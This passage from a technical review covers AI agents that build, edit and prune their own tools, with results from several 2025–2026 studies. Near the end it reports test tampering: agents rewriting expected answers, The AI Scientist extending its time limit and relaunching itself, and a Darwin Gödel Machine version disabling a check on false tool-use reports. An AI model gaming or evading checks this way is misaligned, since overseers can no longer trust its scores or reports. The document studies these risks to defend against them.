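| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text game | 134 | 94.31 | 94.10 | 0.21 |
| WebShop | Shopping on a simulated website | 251 | 39.20 | 39.05 | 0.15 |

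The average falls by 10.28 points, but that number describes none of the eight benchmarks well. GAIA accounts for about two thirds of it.

GAIA's questions may require the agent to read a file, follow a video or run a calculation, which web search alone can't do. The tools the system wrote include one that transcribes YouTube audio and one that simulates a game of chance. The game has 100 numbered balls and three pistons that fire at random, and the question is which ball is most likely to win. The tool plays the game 100,000 times and counts each ball's wins. Without it, the model has to work out the probabilities in prose, much as models did in 2023.

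The drop on GAIA, from roughly 130 correct answers to 36, is far too large to be chance. The higher score is a plain average over GAIA's three difficulty levels, so the count of 130 comes from the scores for each level. The mathematics results are less certain because the drops are three problems in one year's competition and four in the other.

New tools could add little on the last five benchmarks because the agent already had what it needed. Web search finds the documents for HotpotQA, and WebShop comes with its own controls for searching and buying. On WebShop and ALFWorld, the differences amount to less than one task.

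The GAIA result therefore mostly shows the benefit of having the necessary tools, which a person could also have supplied. In the same comparison, OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product that comes with its own tools, scored 67.36. It uses a different model, so the two scores are only roughly comparable, but most of the gain from 21.69 to 76.31 evidently doesn't depend on the agent making the tools itself. The advantage of having the agent make them is that it can meet needs nobody foresaw.

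This also explains why the gain is about 5 points in one study and 55 in another. Live-SWE-agent could already do everything with its command line, though sometimes clumsily, so its tools made the work smoother. The agent in *Mem2Evolve* could not do some of the work at all without new tools. Before letting an agent make tools, an operator can look at its failed tasks to see which situation applies. If the agent fails because it can't open a type of file, a tool will help, whoever writes it. If it opens the file but misunderstands the contents, a new tool probably won't help.

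The choice of test questions matters for the same reason. Shen and colleagues built their test set by removing questions a model could answer from its own knowledge and keeping those that required tools. This is a sensible way to compare tool-making systems, but the gains on such a set will be larger than in everyday work, where many tasks need no new tool.

### What revision and reuse add

New tools often don't work at first, so an agent that can make tools but not revise them would lose much of the benefit. In Cheng and colleagues' system, 32.7% of tools on GAIA passed their tests at the first attempt when the system worked without notes from earlier tool-writing. With such notes, which contain lessons like a common error and its fix, 51.0% passed. For the mathematics problems, the rates were around 63% without notes and 83% with them.

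Even with notes, about half of the tools for GAIA needed at least one revision, and each tool went through an average of 0.94 rounds of correction. The model writes these tests itself, so passing them is weaker evidence that a tool works than passing tests written by someone else. The notes also appear to improve the final answers. When Cheng and colleagues removed them, the GAIA score fell from 76.31 to 67.47.

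Keeping a finished tool for later tasks may bring a further gain. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using code with GPT-5 on 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. In one, the agent wrote new code whenever it needed some, then discarded it. In the other, the system saved its programs as tools, merged similar ones and reused them for later questions.

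The agent with disposable code answered 80 of the 200 questions correctly. The system with a library answered 95 to 103 correctly, depending on how many questions it processed at a time. More than 99% of its tool calls succeeded, compared with 81.8% for the disposable code, and each call used 108 to 188 tokens instead of 518. Li and colleagues suggest that long snippets and error messages fill up the prompt and make the model reason less well. The cost per question was about the same.

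Both agents could write programs, so this experiment measures the value of keeping tools and gives little evidence about the value of making them. The Yunjue system also divides its work among several roles, including a manager and a tool developer, so keeping tools may not account for all of the difference between the agents.

In a longer run, the system built a library of only 97 tools for 2,500 questions. When Li and colleagues froze the library at different points and tested it on 200 questions, accuracy rose sharply between 10% and 40% of the way through the run and only a little after that. An operator could therefore let an agent build a library during a trial period, have someone review it and then stop further additions, with little loss of accuracy if the work stays similar. The agent needs to add tools again when the kind of work changes. The system made a burst of new tools late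 in the run, when the questions moved from mathematics to the social sciences.

### An improvement loop that almost never made tools

The main contrary evidence comes from *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a loop in which a model improves an agent's harness between rounds of practice. In each round, the agent attempts 20 software problems. A model then studies the failures, predicts which problems a change would fix, and edits the harness. The next round tests the prediction. After three rounds, the researchers try the best version on problems not used in the loop.

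The loop could change the agent's instructions, its list of lessons, its tools, and small programs called hooks that run at set moments, such as just before the agent submits its work. It essentially never wrote a tool in runs across eight programming languages and three models.

It nevertheless produced some very large gains. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, went from solving 12.9% of C++ problems to solving 87.1%. The changes were mainly rules. For example, one told the agent not to edit test files, and a second told it to compile the program and run the failing test before submitting. A hook reminded the agent of the second rule if it was about to submit without running a test.

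Rules worked because most of the failures came from the agent's behavior rather than a missing ability. On 81% of the 256 test problems where the agents improved, the original agent had edited a test file. The benchmark adds its own tests to the agent's work before scoring it. If the agent has changed the same file, the two versions conflict and the score is zero, even when the repair is correct. The size of these gains therefore depends partly on how the benchmark works. The starting agent was also deliberately bare. On the C++ problems, the standard mini-SWE-agent already reached 61.9% with the same model.

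Yang and colleagues then asked whether the loop avoided tools because they weren't useful or because it had trouble making them. They chose a type of repair where a tool for finding duplicated code seemed likely to help, wrote the tool themselves and installed it before the loop began.

| Version | Solved before the loop | Solved after the loop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool installed | 11.1% | 22.2% | +11.1 points |
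| Tool already installed | 11.1% | 9.3% | −1.8 points |

According to Yang and colleagues, the tool took up steps and attention that the agent could have given to the useful rules, and the loop spent its rounds trying to make use of the tool instead of adding rules. Even a tool that works perfectly can do harm if it is unnecessary, because the agent has to read its description, decide whether to use it and process its output within a fixed budget (here, 80 steps and $1.50 per attempt).

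This result comes from very few attempts, however. The percentages fit 6, 12 and 5 successes in 54 attempts, which would be three attempts at each of 18 problems. If so, the loss of 1.8 points is a single success, and the two final scores differ by seven successes, which is no more than the margin of error. Yang and colleagues also ran the loop only once in each setting, and a second run might have produced different rules. The experiment gives reason to doubt that more tools are always better, but it can't show how much harm an extra tool usually does.

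The experiment also differs enough from Live-SWE-agent that the two results probably don't directly contradict each other. The loop edits the harness between rounds, so it is meant to find changes that help with many problems in one language. A program that reads one project's catalogue files would be a poor candidate for the loop, but Live-SWE-agent could make one, use it for an hour and discard it. The agent under study also kept its command line, so it could still write scripts during a task. The duplicate finder was a tool the researchers thought would be useful, not one the agent had requested.

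The advice given to the improving model may also have steered it away from writing tools. It included a table of which part of the harness to change first for each type of failure. The table lists instructions, lessons, hooks and the agent's code, but not new tools. The model could ignore this advice, so it doesn't fully explain the result, but a loop with different advice might have written more tools.

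Together, the two studies suggest trying a rule or a reminder first when an agent keeps making the same avoidable mistake, because either takes less work than a tool and may help much more. Tools are worth adding when a particular task calls for one, and the agent doing that task is often best placed to notice.

### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. In *OpenSage*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in a harness that lets an agent write and register its own tools. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 78.4% in this harness and 75.1% in OpenAI's own simple harness. Each score has a margin of error of more than two points, and the harnesses differ in many other ways, so the result can't show what tool-making contributed.

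OpenSage also suggests how often a model makes tools when it has a choice. Across 300 computer security tasks, the agent wrote 39 tools, including programs that generate unusual input files to crash other software. That is about one tool for every eight tasks, compared with more than three per task for Live-SWE-agent, whose instructions call for at least one. The researchers report that performance dropped when they removed the whole tool system, but this also removed a large set of ready-made analysis tools, so the drop doesn't show how much the 39 tools helped. They add that even the best models they tried used features such as tool-writing inconsistently and sometimes misused them.

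Stronger models could gain either more or less than weaker ones from making and revising tools. A stronger model designs better tools and is less likely to get lost while making them, which fits the pattern Xia and colleagues found between GPT-5-Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it also makes fewer mistakes with ordinary commands and may write a helpful script unprompted, so special instructions would add less. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that the gain doesn't simply rise or fall with model strength. GPT-5-mini was the weakest of their three models in the standard harness, yet it gained almost nothing from the improvement loop because it seldom made the mistakes the loop could correct.

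An operator can measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without tool-making, but detecting a small gain takes many tasks. On 50 tasks, a gain of five percentage points means only two or three more tasks solved, too few to distinguish from luck. A trial of that size would still reveal a collapse like the one with GPT-5-Nano, and for many operators that is more urgent to know.

### Why these results say little about editing supplied tools

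Nearly all of this evidence concerns new tools that only the agent uses. Live-SWE-agent writes its scripts for one problem, and no other program depends on them. The systems in *Mem2Evolve* and the Yunjue report keep their tools, but only for their own later tasks. The Yunjue system comes closest to editing a supplied tool when it merges several old tools into one, because it then uses the new version for later questions. A worse merged tool lowers the system's own score but doesn't affect anyone else's work.

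The benchmarks couldn't detect such damage. SWE-bench Verified, for example, scores each problem separately, so an edit that solved the problem but broke a script in another department would count as a success. An edit that also saved ten other people from the same fault would score no higher. A study of supplied tools would also have to track the effects on other users. SkillSmith takes a first step by recording which tools call which.

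In the debt report example, the agent can get the right third-quarter figure by writing its own table reader, and the results on task-local tools apply fairly well to that choice. They don't measure what the company would gain if the agent repaired the shared script instead. That repair may well be worth more than a few points on a benchmark, depending on how many people use the script and how reliably the agent can edit it without breaking their work.

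## How edits break tools, and how to test an edit before using it

Repairing the shared table reader would help everyone who uses it, as long as the repair doesn't break their work. Most harmful edits are accidents that happen because the agent has seen only one use of the tool, and other uses depend on details it hasn't seen.

### Common accidents

The easiest accident to notice is a changed input format. If the table reader switches from column numbers to column headings, a monthly report that still passes column 7 stops with an error. Any mismatch between a tool and its callers can have this effect, whoever introduced it. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a skill gives a Slack tool a channel's name instead of the required ID, so the agent posts its message but can't pin it.

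A changed output can do more damage, because every caller keeps running. Suppose the agent makes the reader return figures in millions instead of billions, which suits the current report. The monthly reports then show numbers a thousand times too large, and no error message appears.

A repair for one case can also harm another. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that searches documents, removes duplicate passages and ranks what remains. An edit installs a better ranking method but accidentally drops the step that removes duplicates. Nothing seems wrong on searches without duplicates, but on the others, copies of the same passage fill the top of the list.

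These losses add up. Yi and colleagues let agents revise their skills over 1,000 rounds of new tasks, then tested them on older tasks they had set aside. Accuracy on the old tasks fell by 18.7 percentage points with one revision method, and by an average of 13.9 points across twelve combinations of benchmark and method. Such systems typically accept an edit after re-running only the task that prompted it, so each edit can look like an improvement while the agent gets worse at other tasks.

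An unedited tool can also stop working when something it depends on changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examined 105 new releases of 57 software projects, and every release made part of the project's existing skills wrong. Six leading agents then tried to update the skills. They scored between 29.9 and 69.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both leaving outdated text and deleting text that is still correct.

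### How often models get a new tool right

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models build tools from a plain description of what is needed. The benchmark includes 86 working MCP servers with 508 tools, along with 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests, which are small checks of a single tool. The model has to design the tool definitions and then write a server that implements them, without seeing the original tools or any specification.

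The scoring has four levels. The first checks whether the server starts up and lists its tools in a valid format. The second compares the new definitions with the originals. The third requires the tools to pass unit tests, under relaxed criteria and then under strict ones that include invalid and extreme inputs. The fourth compares how well a separate model, always the same one, solves the tasks with the new tools and with the originals.

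Each model worked in two ways. In one it wrote everything in a single attempt. In the other it had up to ten steps in which it could run its code, read the errors and make corrections. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Method | Server runs | Definitions match | Relaxed tests | Strict tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Single attempt | 75.9 | 68.8 | 28.1 | 16.1 | 37.2 |
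| GPT-5.1 | With corrections | 94.1 | 86.7 | 42.1 | 24.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Single attempt | 14.0 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | With corrections | 97.7 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 25.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Single attempt | 33.3 | 32.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | With corrections | 97.1 | 72.2 | 36.3 | 21.2 | 47.2 |

Running the code helps models fix crashes. It raised the share of Gemini 3 Flash's servers that worked from 14% to almost 98%. But only about a quarter of its tools then passed the strict tests, and no model in the study did better. A model can use the error message from a crash to fix the problem, but a wrong answer produces no message unless a test catches it.

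The task is harder than editing an existing tool, where the agent starts from working code. Some failures probably also come from a model guessing a reasonable behaviour that differs from the original. A tool that fails the strict tests can still be useful, as the task success of around 60% indicates. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably score higher. An operator can still conclude that a tool running without errors is weak evidence that an edit is correct.

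### SkillSmith's procedure

SkillSmith, the system that Wei and colleagues built, is the most complete published procedure for editing tools that other components use. It begins by working out which component is at fault. For each tool and skill, it calculates a suspicion score from a batch of recent tasks:

suspicion = n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p))

Here n_f is the number of failed tasks that used the component, n_p is the number of successful tasks that used it, and N_f is the total number of failed tasks. Suppose ten tasks failed. Nine of them used the table reader, as did three successful tasks, so its score is 9/√(10 × 12), or 0.82. A currency skill used in four failed tasks and twelve successful ones scores 4/√(10 × 16), or 0.32. The system therefore examines the table reader first, using its call records and unit tests to confirm the fault.

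It can change the tools in only four ways:

| Operation | What it does | What has to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Repairs the code but keeps the inputs and outputs | Nothing |
| Retype | Changes the format of the inputs or outputs | Every caller |
| Extract | Moves logic that several skills repeat into a new tool | The skills that contained it |
| Inline | Moves a tool's logic back into its callers and deletes the tool | Every caller |

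The preferred patch leaves the old code intact and adds a step before or after it, such as cleaning up the input. Removing that step restores the original tool.

Logic may be extracted into a shared tool only if several components use it, unit tests can check it, and it needs no judgement about the particular task. Extraction must also save prompt space. If a skill contains ℓ tokens of repeated logic, the call that replaces it takes ℓ_δ tokens, and k skills share a tool description of ℓ_d tokens, each skill saves ℓ − ℓ_δ − ℓ_d/k tokens. For example, extracting a 100-token correction from three skills, with a 20-token call and a 60-token description, saves 60 tokens per skill. If only one skill needed the correction, the saving would be 20 tokens.

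A change to a tool's format and the matching changes to all its callers go into one bundle, which the system accepts or rejects as a whole. Wei and colleagues prove that this is necessary if every call must match the tool's format exactly, everything must fit together after each edit, and the tool can't accept the old and new formats at once. If the system edited one component at a time, changing the tool first would leave its callers with the old format, and changing a caller first would leave it with a format that the tool doesn't yet accept. Neither edit would be allowed, so the format could never change. If the tool can accept both formats, the callers can move over one by one, much as processes do in Erlang.

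The system tests each bundle before using it:

1. It copies the current library of skills and tools and applies the whole bundle to the copy.
2. It checks that every tool called by an affected component exists and that every call fits the tool's format.
3. It runs unit tests on the changed tools, then integration and regression tests, which check that the components work together and that earlier tasks still succeed.
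4. If everything passes and the improvement justifies any extra text in the prompt, it accepts the copy as a new version.
5. If a test fails, or the budget for testing runs out, it rejects the bundle and leaves the library as it was.

After a failed test, the system runs the same test on the old version. If the old version passes, the bundle of edits must have caused the failure, so the system removes edits piece by piece until it has a small group that still causes the failure. It records that group and does not try it again until one of the components involved has changed.

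Because the system keeps the source of every version, it can also reverse a bundle it accepted earlier by undoing the changes from last to first. This restores the files exactly, but it doesn't recall a report that the finance team has already published with the wrong figure.

### Working through the table reader

In Wei and colleagues' example, the task is to calculate how much a debt figure changed between the first and third quarters. The table is in billions of dollars, but the answer should be in millions. The tool takes a row number and a column number.

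The agent asks for row 5, column 3, and correctly gets 16,228 for the first quarter. It then asks for row 5, column 7, and an error in the tool gives it the wrong third-quarter figure described earlier, 16,174 instead of 16,415. The skill's instructions also leave out the conversion from billions to millions. Because of these two errors, the agent fails the task, reporting that the debt fell by 54 million when it rose by 187,000 million.

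SkillSmith's bundle repairs both. A patch makes the tool handle merged headings, and a retype makes it take row and column names instead of numbers. The skill now passes "Held by Public" and "Q3", checks the unit and converts the result. The same bundle switches every other skill that calls the tool to names. On the staged copy, the check of call formats would catch any skill that still passed a column number, and the original failed call becomes a regression test.

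Besides tidying up the interface, the retype prevents errors that a patch alone would cause. After a patch alone, the three skills that correct for the shifted column would start reading the wrong one. The check of call formats would miss this because the format hadn't changed, so only a test that ran one of those skills and checked its answer would reveal the problem. The retype requires the system to rewrite each call to use column names, which leaves no place for a correction such as "add one to the column number".

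This works because SkillSmith has a complete list of the skills and tools that call the reader. The company's agent has no such list. It can search the project for callers, but it may miss a monthly report on someone else's computer, so the cautious choice is to keep the old function and add a second one that takes headings. Existing callers will get the same results as before, including the fault, until somebody switches them to the new function.

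### What the ablation measured

Wei and colleagues tested parts of the procedure separately, using the model Qwen3.5-122B. WildClawBench simulates office work that takes 15 to 50 steps and requires several tools. SealQA contains factual questions for which web searches return conflicting results.

| Version | WildClawBench score | SealQA score | Regressions | Tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.4 | 33.7 | 2.1% | 3.2% |
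| Fixed tools, editable skills | 34.6 | 29.3 | 3.4% | Not given |
| Unrestricted tool edits | 37.8 | 31.5 | 8.9% | 14.7% |
| Full method without the record of failed edits | 38.2 | 30.4 | 7.6% | 3.5% |

A regression here is a task on which the updated system does worse than before. Unrestricted edits scored 3.2 points higher than fixed tools on average, but they caused more than four times as many regressions and tool errors as the full method, which also scored higher. For an operator whose other work depends on the tools, the extra regressions could easily outweigh the 3.2-point gain.

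The scores are less certain than the error rates. WildClawBench has 38 tasks in the categories tested, with ten attempts at each per day. The 3.6-point gap between unrestricted edits and the full method is therefore roughly 14 attempts out of 380. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the effective sample smaller. On SealQA's 92 test questions, the gap is about two questions.

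The tool error rate counts only calls that stop with an error, so it misses a reader that returns the wrong column without an error. In the last row of the table, where the system had no record of failed edits, its tools crashed almost as rarely as before, but regressions rose from 2.1% to 7.6%.

The comparison also does not show how much the staged tests contribute. Wei and colleagues define "unrestricted" as editing without the four templates and their accompanying caller updates, not as editing without tests. The result is evidence for limiting the form of an edit and updating the callers at the same time. To measure the value of testing on a copy, someone would have to run the full method without that step.

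In a longer experiment, the researchers replaced the code of three tools with functions that do nothing. A system that could edit only skills stayed at about 30% accuracy, while SkillSmith recovered to nearly 70% within 40 rounds. An agent that isn't allowed to edit its tools can do little about a broken one, though an operator who had kept a copy of the three files could have restored them immediately.

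### Applying the procedure during a task

SkillSmith made all of these edits between tasks. On WildClawBench, eight simulated users worked with the agent during the day, and the system analyzed the failures and edited its library at night. Applying the results to edits made during a task is therefore an inference, and some parts of the method apply better than others.

Copying a tool before changing it, checking its callers, installing related changes together and keeping the old version should be just as useful halfway through a task. The suspicion score is much less useful, because the agent has one failure to learn from instead of a batch. The regression tests need a collection of earlier tasks with known answers, which the operator would have to supply. Testing also takes time. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, each round of improvement took about 51 model calls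 and 1.2 million tokens, and few people waiting for a quarterly report would want the agent to stop for that long.

The agent can avoid the delay by copying the table reader into its own temporary folder, repairing the copy and using it to finish the report. It then submits the same repair as a proposed change to the shared script, which the operator can test overnight.

The operator can test the edit by running the old and new readers on tables the company has already processed. If 6 of 200 old tables have merged headings, the two versions should agree on the other 194. Any difference there is a warning, and the operator can spot it without knowing the right answers. The operator still has to run the monthly reports to find out whether any of them corrects for the old fault.

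### What tests miss

A small set of tests can give a false sense of safety. SkillSmith's validation set had 17 questions on OfficeQA and 8 on SealQA. If an edit introduces a fault that affects one question in twenty, 17 randomly chosen questions have a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of missing it, and 8 questions have a 66% chance. The operator would need 59 questions for a 95% chance of catching the fault.

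Yi and colleagues studied more directly which faults get past the tests. In their system, a model writes eight tests from the records of a skill's past successes and failures. Some tests check the answer, some check the steps taken, such as whether the skill removed duplicates before ranking, and some check that the skill doesn't repeat a mistake from an earlier failure. If a proposed edit passes every test, the system commits it. If the edit fails at least five critical tests, the system rejects it immediately and keeps the old version. Otherwise, the agent gets up to three attempts to repair it.

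These tests reduced the loss on old tasks in the 1,000-round experiment from 18.7 points to 7.3. They also lowered accuracy on new tasks from 62.4% to 60.9% and added about 14% more computation. The remaining losses on old tasks show where the tests are weak.

Most obviously, a test protects only the behaviour that it covers. An old task that resembled one of the tests got worse after 4% of accepted edits, while a task that resembled none of them got worse after 18%. Yi and colleagues express the limit as a simple inequality:

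average loss ≤ 1 − coverage

If the tests cover 86% of old tasks and are always right, accuracy falls by at most 14 points, because only the other 14% of tasks can fail. But real tests are sometimes wrong. Covered tasks accounted for 58% of the total loss in the experiment because there were so many of them.

It also matters who writes the tests and when. Yi and colleagues normally keep the tests fixed while the agent repairs a rejected edit. Of the repaired versions that were then accepted, 9% performed worse on old tasks, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests to suit each repaired version. Each new set of tests gives a faulty edit another chance of facing easier ones, and tests based on the edit may treat its mistakes as intended behaviour. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, unlike edits that weaken a test to raise a score.

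Yi and colleagues also tried every pairing of five models, with one doing the work and one writing the tests. The worst test writer for each model was itself, probably because a model repeats its misunderstandings in its tests. An agent that misreads the debt table as being in millions will write a reader that returns millions and a test that checks for them. An operator can reduce this risk with little effort by having a different model write the tests, from the original request and the tool's history, before anyone sees the edit.

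Tests based on past results can also preserve old mistakes. When the researchers planted faulty results in the history of 60 skills and marked them as correct, the tests blocked 31% of correct repairs. Dropping tests that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%, but that requires having the correct answer. If the company's archive contains third-quarter figures from the faulty reader, a test that compares new results with the archive will reject a correct repair.

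Tests are poor at judging tools with irreversible effects, such as sending an email or deleting a record, because the system resets the test environment after each run. On a detection score where 1 is perfect, the method reached 0.90 on 600 ordinary edits but only 0.61 on edits involving irreversible actions. Testing is also weak when several skills are edited at once. A joint check caught 71% of the resulting breakages, but this fell to 52% when a bundle contained five skills.

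Good tests also help people who review edits. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering judged whether edits were harmful. They were right 54.8% of the time without the tests, little better than guessing, and 84.6% of the time with them. Their median time per edit also fell from 95 seconds to 61 with the tests. An operator who requires human approval but shows the reviewer only the changed lines may therefore gain little protection.

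### Faults that appear on reuse

A tool can pass every sensible test for its first task and still be dangerous in its second. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of security flaw. In one pair, a user first asks the agent to unpack an ordinary archive file, and the agent may create and save a tool for this. The user then asks it to unpack a second archive containing a file named so that a careless tool will write it outside the chosen folder, possibly over a system file.

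Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool was flawed. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. Even a perfect inspection of the tool's code would therefore have missed nearly half of the problems.

The rates for individual models ranged from 56% to 76%, but with 25 cases per model, that gap is only five cases, so the ranking means little. The paper's introduction gives the rate as "over 76%", which is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate and was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution. The experiment also can't show that reuse caused the failures, because it didn't include a comparison with agents that wrote a fresh script for the second archive.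 Those agents might have made the same mistake.

In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removes personal details from customer records, using a fixed list of details such as names and telephone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The tool worked as designed both times. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning a tool for flaws before saving it and having a model reconsider its safety each time it is used in a new setting, but they did not test this.

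The researchers tested whether agents notice malicious code in tools from elsewhere. They hid harmful code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time, and the average was about 3%. An explicit one-sentence instruction to assess safety first raised the rate to about 69% for the two models whose results the paper gives, but those models still accepted almost a third of the malicious samples. Since every sample was malicious, the experiment doesn't measure how often the instruction would make an agent refuse a harmless project.

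### Whether capabilities only accumulate

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that faults like these tend to become permanent, an effect they call the "capability ratchet". An agent keeps the tools that help it finish tasks, and nothing rewards it for giving one up, so a tool that is both useful and dangerous stays in the library. Tools that check inputs or permissions slow the work down, so they gradually disappear. Tools that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. An agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email can leak documents, and the number of such combinations grows quickly with the size of the library.

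The survey presents little data to support this pattern. It repeats the "over 76%" figure for agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, although the two Gemini 2.5 models in the experiment scored 56% and 60%. Its most direct evidence comes from examining two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. Neither can withdraw an ability the agent has acquired, return to an earlier version of it, or let unused skills expire, so the survey's description seems fair for those two systems.

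Many self-editing agents delete tools or skills. In the SkillSmith ablation, the version with fixed tools had nine, and the full method finished with six. *Selm* (2026) describes a size-limited library that retires low-value skills and keeps a list of them so that they can't return under the same name. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) retests each specialised skill on fixed tasks and withdraws it if its success rate stays below the level at which it was admitted. *Beyond Gain*, a study of when to retire skills, reports that removing skills the model no longer needs did not detectably reduce performance on its benchmark.

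Agents also lose abilities that nobody meant to remove. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), a library of limited size drops its least-used skills to make room for new ones, and the agent uses what it learned for earlier subjects less and less. The 18.7-point loss that Yi and colleagues measured is similar. A larger library also doesn't necessarily make an agent more capable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robot agents, describes an experiment in which an agent proposed 847 changes and accepted 57. One of its skills grew to 3,056 lines, and the robot never completed the target task in 486 attempts.

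Tools tend to accumulate when developers don't build a way to remove them, which is a common omission. According to *SkillLens* (2026), most research focuses on building skill libraries and pays too little attention to maintaining them. When Wei and colleagues switched off the part of SkillSmith that manages and retires skills, the library grew past 80 components in 100 rounds, compared with fewer than 28 in the full system, and accuracy eventually fell by about half. An overgrown library can therefore hurt performance, which gives developers a reason to prune it apart from safety.

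If an agent has a full command line, deleting one of its tools may also limit it less than it seems to, because the agent can write another script that does the same thing. Deletion matters most when the tool holds something the agent can't recreate, such as a password or access to another company's service.

The survey's point about safety checks is more convincing than its claim about growth. A system that prunes by performance keeps what improves its scores on test tasks. SkillSmith, for example, weighs any gain in accuracy against the extra text in the prompt. A line in a skill that tells the agent to confirm a payment with the account holder uses tokens on every task. If no test task involves a fraudulent request, the line doesn't improve measured accuracy and may be removed. An operator who allows automatic pruning should either exempt such checks or include test tasks that fail without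 them.

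## Edits to tests, monitors and the agent's own model

Automatic pruning removes safety checks slowly, because they don't raise the score. An agent that can edit the program that computes the score can do more damage in one step. In the debt report example, the agent can make the failing test pass by changing one line to enter the wrong figure as the expected answer, while repairing the table reader could take an hour. Oversight tools therefore need different rules from the agent's other tools.

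### Why a score can favour the wrong edit

A test suite gives people a number to use in place of what they actually want to know:

measured score = real quality + measurement error

Real quality is how well the software works for all its users. Measurement error is everything else that affects the test score, such as luck, gaps in the tests, or changes to the tests.

Suppose the company scores its table reader on 20 tables. The reader gets 14 of them right, or 70%, and this happens to be its true success rate on all the company's tables. An agent could then produce either of two new versions:

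| Version | What the agent changed | Real quality | Measurement error | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Nothing | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| A | The code that handles merged headings | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| B | The expected answers in the six failing tests | 70 | +30 | 100 |

A manager who sees only the last column will choose version B because it scores 15 points higher than version A there, even though it is 15 points worse.

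Larger test suites reduce errors due to chance. With 20 randomly chosen tables, a reader whose true rate is 70% typically scores about 10 points too high or too low. With 2,000, the typical error is about one point. But a larger suite doesn't help with version B, because an agent that can edit six expected answers can edit 600 with a short script.

Choosing the best-scoring of many versions also tends to pick a lucky one, even if no agent changes a test. If ten versions all have a real quality of 70, and the company tries each on its own random set of 20 tables, the best of them will score about 85 on average, which makes it look as good as the genuine repair. A second set of tables that the agent cannot reach would expose both problems, because the lucky version and version B would each score about 70 on it.

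The worse an agent would score honestly, the stronger its incentive to edit the test. Suppose a reviewer catches a share p of test edits and scores those versions zero. Version B then averages 100 × (1 − p), which is less than version A's 85 once the reviewer catches more than 15% of the edits. If honest work could score only 20, the reviewer would have to catch more than 80%. Surprisingly good results on very hard tasks therefore deserve the closest review.

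An agent usually receives no reward for passing a test while it works on a task, but scores still influence what it does. Developers train models by making high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if tampering raised scores during training, the model becomes more likely to tamper. A self-improvement loop keeps whichever version scores best. An operator who asks an agent only to "make the tests pass" also makes the score the goal.

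### The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine

An early case that attracted wide attention involved The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out research on its own. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced it in August 2024. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a news item from an information standards body, relays that the system unexpectedly tried to change its experiment code. When its experiments took too long, it sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

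*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a critical commentary, quotes two other incidents from Sakana's paper. In one, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in. In the other, it saved a copy of its progress at every step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Neither change improved a score, but both show why operators want limits on time and storage that the agent can't change.

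The code that Sakana later released supports a milder reading of the time limit case. The lines the system tried to change resemble timing code in the experiment files, which it was supposed to edit, and look nothing like the harness code that enforces the limit. The released instructions also don't tell it to leave the limit alone. An earlier version may have been different. If the limit was in an experiment file, the system had permission to edit that file, and the developers had put an oversight tool in the wrong place.

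The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana and academic researchers presented in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round, it picks one, has it edit its own code, and tests the result on a set of programming problems. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, and later rounds can build on it.

In the main experiment, most of the improvement was probably real. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench problems, up from 20%. It had improved its own tools, for example by letting its editor replace one piece of text instead of a whole file. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best version solved 59.5% of 200 problems, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. On a benchmark it had not practised on, the best version solved 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original. Measurement error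 from the original tests would be unlikely to carry over to new models and new problems.

The result was different when the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in its agents, which sometimes reported using a tool they had not run. The researchers wrote a check to detect these false reports and used it to score each new version. One version got a perfect score by interfering with the check instead of fixing the fault, despite instructions to leave the check alone. The researchers discovered this from the archive, which recorded every change to the code.

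The same system produced a real improvement in one experiment and a false one in the other. The researchers had suggested making part of such a system unmodifiable, so that that part could evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary.

More recent projects still give agents written bans. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells its agent to make one focused change to itself, leave tests and evaluation infrastructure alone, and not build in information about a particular benchmark. Protecting the test files would not be enough, because an agent that stores the answers in its own code can raise its score without editing a test. But an agent can break a written ban, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

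### How often current models do this

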